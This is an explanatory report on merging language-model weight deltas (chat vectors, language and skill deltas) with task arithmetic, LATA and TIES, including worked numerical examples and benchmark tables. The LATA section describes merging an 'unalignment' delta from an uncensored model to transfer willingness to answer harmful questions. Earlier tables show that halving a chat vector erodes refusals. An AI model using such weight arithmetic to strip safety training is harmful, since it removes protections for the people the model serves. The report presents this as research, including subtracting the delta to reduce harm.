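# Merging chat vectors with language, domain and skill deltas: TIES, DARE and evolutionary search

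## Chat vectors and other weight deltas

A chat vector is the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model. Adding it to another model trained from the same base, such as one with extra training on Korean text, gives that model much of the chat model's behaviour without further training. Developers of models for smaller languages and specialist fields often add several such differences at once, one for chat, one for the language and perhaps another for mathematics. Differences that work well alone may still interfere with each other when they are added together.

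### How a chat model comes about

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, most of them arranged in grids called matrices. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. Given some text, the model uses its weights in a series of multiplications and additions to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The size and direction of each adjustment come from the gradient, which measures how the error would change if a given weight changed slightly. Training takes so much computation because it requires computing gradients for billions of weights over billions of tokens.

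*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) divides the making of a modern model into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on vast amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. In preference training, they train it to favour the answers people prefer when comparing several. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human judgements, then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives the chat model's answers.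 Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, uses human comparisons without a reward model.

In continual pretraining, a builder keeps training a finished base model to predict the next token, now on text in one language or subject. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) did this to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) had only about 433 million tokens for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, even after adding machine-translated text and some English. A model trained this way writes the new language better, but it is still a base model and has not been trained to chat.

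### Why builders do not simply repeat the chat training

In most written languages, conversations are harder to find than raw text. *Soro* (2026), a model for Tajik, had 1.9 billion tokens of text but only 40,000 instruction examples. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) report in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* that Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset, has 472 hand-annotated examples in Burmese. Slovene also lacked a large, good instruction set, so *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) created one with 53,983 pairs. These pairs serve the supervised step, and preference training would also need human comparisons.

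Translating a large developer's chat data is rarely an option either, because most developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training code or datasets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the three best-known open-weight developers, were all in the bottom half of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose. Huang and colleagues could not obtain the data behind Llama 2's RLHF, so they could not train a matching model to compare with the chat vector.

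Developers often release the weights of both the base model and the chat model, even when they don't publish the training data. Subtracting the base weights from the chat weights recovers the effect of that data without needing the data itself. Merging also takes almost no compute, since it is a single pass of addition with no gradients, whereas RLHF keeps several models in memory at once and is prone to instability. However, the method requires a public base model, and Yamaguchi and colleagues list several families, including Phi-4 and EXAONE-3.5, that have been released only as chat models.

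### Deltas and their sum

The general idea comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task from its weights afterward, element by element, and called the result a task vector. This report calls any such difference a delta. A delta has one entry for each weight in the model, recording how far and in which direction training moved that weight.

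Ilharco and colleagues found that adding and subtracting weight deltas changes a model's behaviour in the expected ways. Subtracting a delta from training on toxic comments cut the toxic share of GPT-2 Large's output from 4.8% to 0.8%. In image classification, a model with two deltas added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialised models, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%. Merging by a plain weighted sum has since been called task arithmetic.

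Huang and colleagues applied this to chat. Their two formulas are:

chat vector = chat weights − base weights

new chat model = continually pretrained weights + chat vector

The base weights in the first line and the continually pretrained weights in the second must trace back to the same base model. In their tests, the resulting model could follow instructions and decline inappropriate requests in the new language. *GIFT* (2026) credits both their method and RE-Adapt with pioneering the approach. The chat vector contains everything post-training did to the weights, which can include reinforcement learning and other stages beyond instruction tuning, as *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes. The subtraction doesn't separate the changes behind politeness, refusal and mathematical skill from one another.

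The second formula hides a symmetry. A continually pretrained model is itself the base plus a delta, the language delta (or domain delta, if the extra text was medical or legal). So the new chat model is the base plus two deltas, and there is no reason to stop at two:

merged weights = base weights + c₁ × delta₁ + c₂ × delta₂ + …

Each c is a merge coefficient, which multiplies a delta before it is added to the sum. Zamir and colleagues used this form for Chichewa. After trying a range of values, they chose 0.4 for the chat vector of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.6 for the delta of their own Chichewa model. That model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so its delta was not purely a language delta. Skill deltas can be added in the same way. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) multiplies the delta of a reasoning-trained model by a coefficient and adds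 it to Japanese models.

It helps to follow a single weight, with invented numbers. Suppose it stands at 0.50 in the base model. Chat training raised it to 0.58, and continual pretraining, starting again from 0.50, lowered it to 0.47. The chat vector's entry for this weight is then +0.08 and the language delta's is −0.03. With both coefficients at 1, the merged weight is

0.50 + 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.55

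and with the Chichewa coefficients it is

0.50 + 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.6 × (−0.03) = 0.514.

A merging program does this for every weight in the model. When the coefficients add up to 1, the base cancels out and the sum becomes an ordinary weighted average of the two trained models. Here that average is 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.6 × 0.47, which also comes to 0.514. The two deltas in this example push the weight in opposite directions, so each undoes part of the other.

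### Why the models must share a base

Element-by-element addition needs two models of the same shape. Ilharco and colleagues state this limit and add that all their experiments used models from one pretrained starting point. Sharing a starting point matters just as much as having the same shape, though the need for it is less obvious.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why models being merged should start from the same base. Hidden units, the intermediate values that each layer computes, have no natural order. If two units in a layer swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same output. A simple network with k hidden layers of n units each can therefore appear in (n!)ᵏ equivalent arrangements. Two separately trained networks end up in unrelated arrangements, so adding their weights position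 by position is like adding two spreadsheets whose columns are in different orders. Models that start from the same base inherit its arrangement, and fine-tuning normally changes the weights too little to disrupt it.

Distance matters as well. Song and Zheng give a bound for the simplest merge, the midpoint between two trained models. Its error exceeds the average error of the two by at most

(L / 8) × (distance between the two models)²

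where L measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. Models from a common base tend to sit close together, so the ceiling on the damage is low. The bound is only a ceiling, and L is hard to know for a real language model, but it does suggest that shared ancestry might not be enough if the relatives have drifted far apart.

Lin and colleagues tested roughly this on five checkpoints saved at different points in a single pretraining run of OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics data and moved the resulting deltas from one checkpoint to another. Before any delta was added, the last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Adding the delta from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint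 directly. Adding the delta from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered the score to 19.6%. A delta that merely lacked useful content would have left the score near 65.5%, so the drop can't be explained just by the early checkpoint being a weak model with little to transfer.

A chat vector can also work as well on a close relative of its original base model as on that model itself. Lin and colleagues added the chat vector of Llama 3.0 8B to the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 36.4% to 83.3%. Meta's own Llama 3.1 chat model scored 80.5%. The chat vector method depends on this tolerance, since continual pretraining has already moved the model's weights away from those of the original base.

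Plain addition is unsuitable for models with no common base. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) uses gradients from the receiving model to filter out the parts of another model's delta that do not fit. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) tries to transfer a delta even between models of different widths. Nearly all the merges in the following sections stay within one model family.

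### When the vocabulary changes

Even with a shared base, merging can be difficult because builders who adapt a model to a new language often change its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. They do this because a vocabulary designed mainly for English splits other scripts into tiny fragments. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that Amharic text takes 3.48 times as many steps with the standard vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as with an expanded one. To expand the vocabulary, they train a separate tokenizer on text in the target language and append its 10,000 most frequent tokens that the model lacks.

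The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and the output layer, which gives each token a score, both have a slot for every token. If a builder adds 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary, both matrices grow by 10,000 slots, while the chat model's matrices stay the same size. Subtraction is then undefined for the new slots, and if the builder has replaced the old vocabulary, even the old slots no longer match. Builders usually leave both layers out of the merge and keep the adapted model's versions. Huang and colleagues did this with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model derived from Mistral 7B with a different vocabulary size.

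Excluding these two layers also leaves out the weights for the few special tokens that chat models rely on to mark where each speaker's turn starts and stops. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who merge an adapted chat model with the original one, copy these weights back by hand. When they skipped that step with Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 58% to 37%.

### Tools and tests

*Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes mergekit, an open-source program that can make most of the merges in later sections. The user lists the models, method and coefficients in a short text file. The program loads weights only as it needs them, so it can run even on a laptop without a graphics processor.

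A few benchmarks recur in the experiments. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems that human translators rendered in other languages, including Bengali and Telugu. In HumanEval, a model completes a Python function from its opening and description, and the completed code is run against tests. MBPP similarly tests code written for short, beginner-level Python tasks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception, and measures whether the model repeats the error.

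## How a chat vector and another delta interfere

The experiments that introduced chat vectors also produced a clear case of interference. Huang and colleagues added Llama 2's chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which another team had continually pretrained on Chinese. The merged model followed instructions but answered many Chinese prompts in English. Halving the chat vector got the model to answer in Chinese again, but it lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

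### The Chinese-LLaMA experiments

Huang and colleagues worked mainly with two families of 13B models. One was their own Traditional Chinese model and a copy they fine-tuned on about 80,000 prompts and responses from GPT-4. The other was Chinese-LLaMA and its fine-tuned version, Chinese-Alpaca.

They measured instruction following with the Vicuna benchmark, 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 translated into Chinese. GPT-4 also graded the responses from 0 to 10, with its own answers counting as 10. For safety, they took 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven areas, including insults, crime and privacy, and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether each response was unsafe. They also used a language detector to count how many responses were in Chinese.

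Adding the chat vector to a Llama 2 model continually pretrained on Chinese gave a Vicuna score of 7.03, against 6.13 for a fine-tuned copy of that model. Adding it to the fine-tuned copy gave 7.37. Continuing to pretrain Llama 2's chat model on Chinese and then fine-tuning it gave only 6.46. The method also worked on other models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary fine-tuning. Breeze scored 7.77 with Mistral's chat vector at a coefficient of 0.5, compared with 7.34 for its own instruction-tuned version.

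Chinese-LLaMA was harder:

| Chinese-LLaMA 13B version | Vicuna score | Vicuna answers in Chinese | Safety responses in Chinese | Unsafe responses to insult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continually pretrained + full chat vector | 7.07 | 65.0% | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Continually pretrained + half chat vector | 4.61 | 100% | 99.9% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
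| Fine-tuned + full chat vector | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuned + half chat vector | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 1.5% |

Neither strength worked well without fine-tuning. At half strength, the model lost much of its safety training and its ability to follow instructions. At full strength, its score of 7.07 overstates its quality, because about a third of the scored answers were not in Chinese.

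With the chat vector at half strength, the fine-tuned model kept its score and answered entirely in Chinese. However, it already scored 7.58 without the chat vector, and a gain of 0.31 on 80 questions with a single grader isn't much. The safety result is a little more persuasive because unsafe responses to insult prompts fell from 10 in 200 to 3.

In a later test, a 7B model fine-tuned on Traditional Chinese scored 1.64 on the English version of the benchmark, while a continually pretrained 7B model with the chat vector scored 7.04. The chat vector evidently preserves a good deal of English ability, which may explain the English answers to Chinese questions.

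### Why one coefficient may not be enough

If chat training taught Llama 2 to follow instructions and to reply in English, a single merge coefficient strengthens or weakens both behaviors together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a continually pretrained model follows instructions acceptably only when the chat vector's coefficient is at least 0.8, and reliably answers in Chinese only when the coefficient is at most 0.6. No coefficient meets both conditions. Fine-tuning the model on Chinese instructions before adding the chat vector removes the lower limit, because the model can already follow instructions, so any coefficient up to 0.6 works.

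The Chinese-LLaMA results fit this pattern, but they don't prove it. Huang and colleagues tried only coefficients of 0.5 and 1, so some value in between might have worked tolerably even without fine-tuning. They left the search for the best value to later research.

### Small changes and opposite signs

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-MERGING*, identify two causes of interference. One is that unimportant entries in one delta can affect important entries in another when the two are merged. Most of a delta's entries hardly matter. When the team reset all but the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven small language-model add-ons, each trained for a different task, average performance stayed about the same.

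If chat training raised a weight by 0.08 and language training raised it by only 0.004, averaging the two deltas gives 0.042, which cuts the chat model's important change almost in half. Adding them at full strength gives 0.084, close to the chat model's 0.08. This dilution is therefore mainly a problem for averages. When Yadav and colleagues merged pairs of fine-tuned T5 models, an older family from Google, averaging lowered performance by about 10%, while task arithmetic, which lets the builder choose a larger coefficient, barely lowered it.

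The other cause is sign conflict, where one delta raises a weight that the other lowers. Yadav and colleagues found such conflicts even between two models, after keeping only the largest 20% of changes. Conflicts became more common as they added models, and also appeared between models trained on the same task.

Within a single delta, reversing the signs of more and more of the largest 20% or 30% of entries steadily destroyed performance, while reversing the rest had little effect. A large change in the wrong direction is therefore harmful, but this doesn't show that most sign conflicts are. When two deltas conflict, the larger change usually keeps its sign and is only reduced. The T5 pairs merged almost without loss under task arithmetic, which doesn't resolve sign conflicts, so the number of conflicts is a poor measure of damage.

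### Deltas of unequal size

A chat vector is usually small. Fine-tuning typically changes a weight by no more than about 0.002, according to *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Continual pretraining uses far more text and changes the weights more.

Yu and colleagues merged the chat version of Qwen1.5 14B with Sailor 14B, a Qwen1.5 model further pretrained on South-East Asian languages. Sailor averaged 59.90 on multilingual tests and the chat model 53.74. The best merge by averaging or task arithmetic scored 40.72, well below both original models, although it kept most of the chat model's instruction following (66.30 against 68.08). Methods that discard part of each delta did worse on both, scoring 28.69 on the multilingual tests and 51.72 on instruction following.

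The ability that came from the larger delta suffered most here, although one might expect the larger delta to outweigh the smaller one. Scaling may explain this. If language training moved a weight by 0.02, a coefficient of 0.5 keeps only 0.01 of that change. The missing 0.01 is five times the size of a typical chat change.

Yu and colleagues suspect that hand-set coefficients are the cause, since these work best when the deltas are similar in size. Their method, WIDEN, ranks the changes within each model and uses the ranks to decide how much each change counts. It scored 59.67 on the multilingual tests and 66.75 on instruction following.

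### Counting the chat training twice

Many published mathematics and coding models started from a chat model, not from a base model. If a builder subtracts the base weights from such a model, the result contains the whole chat vector as well as the new skill. Adding the chat vector again gives

chat vector + (chat vector + skill) = 2 × chat vector + skill

With two skill models of this kind and no separate chat vector, the chat training still counts twice.

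*Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the shared part can be. It compares Llama 3 8B's chat vector with the difference between an uncensored fine-tune and the base model, using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Only a handful of layers had a cosine below 0.9, so the second difference was mostly the same as the chat vector.

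Subtracting the chat model's weights instead of the base model's removes the obvious duplication. Chen and colleagues argue that some remains, because training a model on mathematics questions and answers also trains it further to follow instructions. Two skill deltas might then both strengthen instruction following.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, likewise argue that summing deltas with shared directions reinforces those directions repeatedly and distorts the merge. Their method removes the repeated part before adding the deltas. When merging five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 59.18 across the five target tasks, against 57.28 for task arithmetic. It also makes several other changes, so the gain can't be attributed to removing the repeated part alone.

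A language delta that comes purely from continual pretraining of the base model avoids this problem because it contains no chat training. The Chichewa and Chinese-Alpaca models still have it because their developers also fine-tuned them on instructions. Coefficients that add up to 1, such as the 0.4 and 0.6 in the Chichewa merge, keep what the two deltas share at full size but shrink what only one of them contains. Coefficients of 1 and 1 keep what is unique to each delta at full size but double what they share.

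### Why the angle between deltas is a poor guide

Two deltas can interfere with each other even when they are orthogonal, meaning they are at right angles and have no direction in common. Some researchers look for interference by measuring the angle between deltas, but a little calculus shows that a right angle doesn't rule it out.

Let a be the chat vector and b the other delta. The chat loss measures how badly a model does on chat data. Near the base model, a small change d in the weights gives approximately

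loss(base + d) ≈ loss(base) + g'd + ½ d'Hd

Here g is the gradient at the base model and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the loss curves. The mark ' turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. Substituting a + b for d and multiplying out gives

change from both = change from a alone + change from b alone + a'Hb

The effect of the merge differs from the sum of two independent effects only by the cross term a'Hb. The merged model is worse at chat than the separate effects would suggest if this term is positive, and better if it is negative.

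The angle between the two deltas depends on their dot product a'b, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The cross term also weights those products by curvature, and it can include products of entries for different weights. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by studying how models forget earlier tasks, finding that ordinary orthogonality is the right test only when the loss curves equally in every direction.

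Consider a model with just two weights. Let x and y be their changes from the base model, and let the chat loss be

½ × [9(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]

At the base model, where x and y are both 0, the loss is 5. Chat training moves the weights to (1, 1), where the loss is 0, so the chat vector is (1, 1). H has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the chat loss is much more sensitive to x than to y.

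Now let the language delta be (1, −1). Its dot product with the chat vector is 1 − 1 = 0, so the two are orthogonal, but the cross term is 9 − 1 = 8. Adding both deltas at full strength puts the weights at (2, 0), where the chat loss is ½ × (9 + 1) = 5, so the merged model is no better at chat than the base model.

The two deltas have opposite signs on the second weight, but that conflict accounts for only 0.5 of the damage. The other 4.5 comes from the first weight, where their signs match. Each delta raises that weight by 1, and adding both raises it too far.

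A language delta of (0, 1.41) has the same length but lies only 45 degrees from the chat vector. Merging it gives a chat loss of about 1. Although it overlaps with the chat vector far more than the orthogonal delta did, it does a fifth of the damage because it changes only the weight that matters less.

*Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models* (Moayedikia, 2026) works through a similar two-weight case and concludes that orthogonality is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge. Real deltas can be close to orthogonal, as in Gemma 3 27B, where the cosine between a chat delta and a language delta was only about 0.03. A later section describes safety deltas that fail in a merge despite being orthogonal to the others.

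### What the coefficients change

Moayedikia measures damage relative to the fine-tuned model instead of the base. If chat training has reached the minimum of the chat loss, adding b at full strength raises that loss by ½ b'Hb, with no cross term. This agrees with the calculation from the base because the gradient is zero at the minimum, so g + Ha = 0 and the cross term a'Hb cancels g'b, the first-order effect of b alone. In the example, ½ b'Hb is again 5.

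The cross term returns when the chat vector's coefficient is not 1. If cₐ is the coefficient on the chat vector and c_b the one on the other delta, the rise in chat loss is

½ × [c_b² × b'Hb + 2c_b(cₐ − 1) × a'Hb + (cₐ − 1)² × a'Ha]

The first term is the damage from the other delta, and the last is the damage from using less than the whole chat vector. When cₐ is below 1 and a'Hb is positive, the middle term is negative and reduces the total damage, because the other delta supplies part of what the scaled-down chat vector lacks.

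This may explain Huang and colleagues' results. Chinese-Alpaca's delta already contained instruction training, which could make up for half of the missing chat vector. The delta of the model that was only continually pretrained contained no instruction training. Nobody computed the terms for these models, so this is an interpretation.

For the Sailor merge, the same formula can be written for the language loss. Scaling down the language delta then increases that loss by ½ × (c_b − 1)² × b'Hb, where H now describes the language loss. Doubling the size of the delta quadruples the increase. *AdaRank* (2025) makes the same point about the separate components of a delta, where a component's first-order effect on the loss scales with its size and its second-order effect scales with the square of its size.

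If the loss curves upward in every direction, the loss of a weighted average of models can't exceed the same weighted average of their losses. *A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* (2024) derives this for the second-order approximation of the loss around the pretrained weights. In the two-weight example, averaging the chat model with the orthogonal language model gives a chat loss of 0.5, compared with 5 for the full sum. However, the bound can still be high, because one of the parent models may be bad at the task. It also doesn't cover adding deltas at full strength, as Huang and colleagues first did.

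### How well the theory predicts real merges

The second-order formula is exact only when the loss is quadratic. Störk tested such a case with simple classifiers of rotated handwritten digits. A merge that accounted for curvature reached 88.5% accuracy, close to the 90.3% of separate classifiers for each rotation. Its residual error was 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge that ignored curvature.

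Moayedikia tested a slightly harder case, small classifiers whose loss is not quadratic. The curvature term was typically off by 2.9% at a tenth of full strength, 22% at full strength and 38% at double strength. It may therefore be inaccurate for language deltas, which can be large.

The idea did worse still on BERT, an older language model. Moayedikia merged pairs of fine-tuned models in 240 evaluations and tried to rank the merges by damage. The curvature-based prediction had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual damage, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The distance between the merged and fine-tuned weights was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.39. In 73 evaluations the merged model had a lower loss than the fine-tuned one, which this kind of prediction does not allow for. The full matrix H is too large to compute for BERT, so Moayedikia used a rough approximation from the optimiser,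 with one number per weight. Either this approximation or the quadratic approximation of the loss could explain the poor predictions.

The argument against relying on angles has better support. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) trained add-ons for mathematics, code, safety and other tasks on Qwen2.5 models, then rescaled the deltas to equal length. They compared each merged model's next-token probabilities with a prediction built from the two deltas' separate effects, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the merge's total movement from the base model. On code prompts, the gap was about 6 percentage points larger for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the two gaps were almost equal. Both tests used the same deltas, so the angles between them were also the same. The second-order account predicts this result, because H depends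 on the data used to measure the loss.

Prompt format mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues put the same code prompts into the template used in training, the difference shrank from 6.9 points to 0.3. They attribute this to how the percentage is calculated, not to a real drop in interference. A builder who tests a merge only in the training template could therefore miss a problem that appears with other prompts.

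*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) adds a training penalty that makes the deltas of image models more orthogonal, and presents the lower cosines between them as evidence of less interference. The penalty may well help where curvature is fairly even, but a cosine does not itself measure damage.

Making deltas orthogonal after training has a further limit. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves that a filter that leaves two abilities almost intact can't remove all the interference between them, as measured by their effect on behaviour. For example, if the interference is 0.3 on a scale where each ability has length 1, a filter that distorts each ability by at most 10% must leave interference of at least 0.09.

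### Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic

Chen and colleagues designed Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic, or LATA, to reduce double counting. It applies to skill models trained from a chat model, and it works in four steps:

1. Compute the chat vector, and subtract the base weights from the skill model to get a difference that contains both chat and skill training.
2. Compute the cosine between these two differences in each layer. A high cosine suggests that the layer mostly reflects instruction following, and a low one that it has more to do with the skill.
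3. Subtract the chat model's weights from the skill model, and multiply each layer of the result by a number that is larger where the cosine is lower.
4. Add the reweighted deltas to the chat model, using merge coefficients as usual.

For Gemma-2-9B, the multipliers rose in even steps from nearly 0 for the layer most similar to the chat vector to 1 for the least similar. For Llama-3-8B, Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic scale, which sharply reduces fewer of the layers. A third version drops every layer whose cosine similarity with the chat vector exceeds a threshold.

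They merged models for mathematics, code and "unalignment", meaning willingness to answer harmful questions. GPT-4 rated the last of these from 1 to 5, and a high harm score counted as a successful transfer. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where a lower figure means better prediction. These are the results with all three skills and the same coefficient for each:

| Model and method | Coefficient | Perplexity | Harm score | GSM8K | HumanEval |
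|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, task arithmetic | 0.5 | 10.35 | 1.75 | 84.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LATA | 0.5 | 10.29 | 1.42 | 85.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, task arithmetic | 1.0 | 12.26 | 3.64 | 71.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LATA | 1.0 | 11.05 | 2.64 | 82.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, task arithmetic | 0.5 | 9.94 | 3.63 | 66.3% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, LATA | 0.5 | 9.91 | 3.79 | 73.2% | 23.8% |

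On Gemma, LATA's advantage over task arithmetic in mathematics and code is slight at a coefficient of 0.5 and large at 1. But LATA's evenly spaced multipliers average about one half, so LATA at 1 adds roughly as much as task arithmetic at 0.5, which has better perplexity, mathematics and code scores. LATA also transferred less of the unalignment skill at both coefficients, as expected if it mostly shrinks the deltas. Much of its benefit on Gemma could therefore come from making smaller changes overall rather than from choosing the right layers.

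Chen and colleagues also tried raising only the unalignment coefficient. With 1.5 for unalignment and 0.5 for the other two skills, LATA beat task arithmetic on all four measures. The margins were narrow except in perplexity, which was 10.43 for LATA and 11.88 for task arithmetic. This result is the best evidence that the choice of layers matters.

LATA had mixed results on Llama. It raised the mathematics score by about 7 points but lowered the code score by 6. When Chen and colleagues merged only the mathematics and unalignment deltas, LATA had the lowest mathematics score and the worst perplexity of the five methods they compared.

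On Gemma, the layers least like the chat vector mostly came after layer 20, especially between layers 26 and 30. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier layers interpret the instruction and later ones produce the answer. The layer rankings for mathematics and code were also very similar. LATA selects layers by cosine similarity, so it shares a weakness with any method based on angles, which is that a layer closely resembling the chat vector may also contain changes that the skill depends on. The loss of coding ability on Llama would be consistent with that.

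The threshold version worked better for removing a behaviour. Chen and colleagues took the delta of an uncensored Llama 3 model, dropped every layer with a cosine above 0.95, and subtracted the remaining layers, about a tenth of the total, from models for five other languages. The German model's harm score fell from 3.60 to 2.57, and scores on ordinary language tests stayed close to the originals.

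LATA did worse in most cases when combined with TIES and DARE, which work on individual weights instead of whole layers. This may be because TIES and DARE set some of the entries to zero in the layers that LATA had kept.

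## TIES: trimming small changes and resolving sign conflicts

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to reduce sign conflicts and dilution by small changes. The name is short for "trim, elect sign and merge". Builders need data only if they want to tune its settings.

### The algorithm

TIES starts from two or more deltas of the same base model and takes three steps.

1. **Trim.** In each delta, keep the k% of entries that are largest in absolute size, and set the rest to zero. The share kept is the density. Write t₁, t₂ and so on for the trimmed entries of the different deltas at one weight.
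2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight, add up the trimmed entries and take the sign of the total:

   elected sign = sign(t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

3. **Merge.** Average only the entries that have the elected sign. Zeros and entries with the other sign count neither in the sum nor in the divisor. If m entries remain,

   merged entry = (sum of the entries with the elected sign) / m

The last operation scales the result and adds it to the base:

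merged weight = base weight + λ × merged entry

Yadav, Tam and Choshen, in *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, compare merging to a vote on each weight, where a model that barely changed the weight abstains. TIES weights each vote by the size of the change. If three deltas have entries of +2, +3 and −4, the increases total 5 and outweigh the decrease, so TIES discards the −4 and averages the other two to +2.5. With +1, +2 and −4, the increases total only 3, so the decrease wins. Hugging Face's *Model merge*, part of the documentation for a library of small add-on modules, describes TIES tools that can choose the sign either by total size or by how many deltas have each sign.

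TIES trims each delta separately. At a density of 20%, a chat vector keeps the largest fifth of its entries by magnitude, even if all of them are smaller than the smallest entry kept from the language delta.

### A worked example

Take five weights and keep three of the five entries in each delta. The numbers are invented, in units of 0.001.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
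|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | +2 | −1 | +0.1 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Language delta | −6 | −5 | +4 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Chat vector after trimming | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Language delta after trimming | −6 | −5 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected sign | − | − | + | − | + |
| TIES result, λ = 1 | −6 | −5 | +4 | −2 | +1.5 |
| Plain sum | −4 | −6 | +4.1 | −1.5 | +1.7 |

Trimming helps the chat vector at the last two weights. At weight 4, it removes the language delta's +0.5, which would have cancelled a quarter of the chat change in a plain sum. At weight 5, it removes the language delta's +0.2, which would have diluted the chat change in the average.

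At weight 1, by contrast, TIES erases the chat change of +2, even though it is one of the two largest in the chat delta. The plain sum, −4, at least differs from what language training alone would have produced.

### What the election does with two deltas

When two deltas are merged, TIES resolves every sign conflict by keeping the larger entry whole and discarding the smaller one. If chat training changes a weight by a and language training changes it by b, with opposite signs, the sum a + b has the sign of whichever entry is larger in size, and TIES keeps the entry with that sign. Counting signs instead would not help, because there is always one of each.

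A language delta is often much larger than a chat vector, so it may win most of these contests. The damage to the chat vector is then a product of three shares:

chat entries lost = share that meet a surviving language entry × share of those in conflict × share of conflicts that the language delta wins

One half is a reasonable guess for the middle factor. *Preserve to Expand* (2026) found sign disagreement in 45% to 49% of entries between pairs of language updates in a speech-recognition model after TIES trimming, close to the 50% expected by chance. The paper compared two languages rather than a language and a chat vector, but near-orthogonal deltas should behave similarly.

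If the signs disagree on half the weights that both deltas change, and the language delta's sign always prevails, keeping the whole language delta removes half of the trimmed chat vector. Keeping only a fifth of the language delta reduces the loss to 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, provided the large changes in the two deltas fall on unrelated weights. Real deltas may well concentrate their large changes on the same weights, which would raise that figure. A low density for the language delta therefore protects the chat vector, but sacrifices some of the language adaptation. Neither percentage measures lost ability, since some entries matter far more than others. In a safety merge described in a later section, one delta's sign prevailed in 73.5% of the conflicts.

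### Averaging instead of summing

Averaging also has a less obvious effect. Suppose chat training raised two weights by 2 each, language training lowered the first by 6 and raised the second by 6, and all four changes survive trimming.

| | First weight | Second weight | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector alone | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| Plain sum | −4 | +8 | +4 |
| TIES, averaging the survivors | −6 | +4 | −2 |
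| TIES, summing the survivors | −6 | +8 | +2 |

The plain sum preserves the chat vector's net change of +4, because the language changes cancel across the two weights. TIES with averaging turns it into −2, because the language change is kept at full size where the deltas conflict but reduced by averaging where they agree. Raising λ only makes the result more negative. Summing the surviving changes instead of averaging them keeps half of the original +4. Net change doesn't measure model quality, but the example shows that resolving sign conflicts can leave a merge further from the chat model than ignoring them would.

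Averaging also makes λ behave differently from a task-arithmetic coefficient, because no single value of λ reproduces addition at every weight. With λ = 2, two entries that agree in sign contribute their full sum, but an entry that stands alone is doubled.

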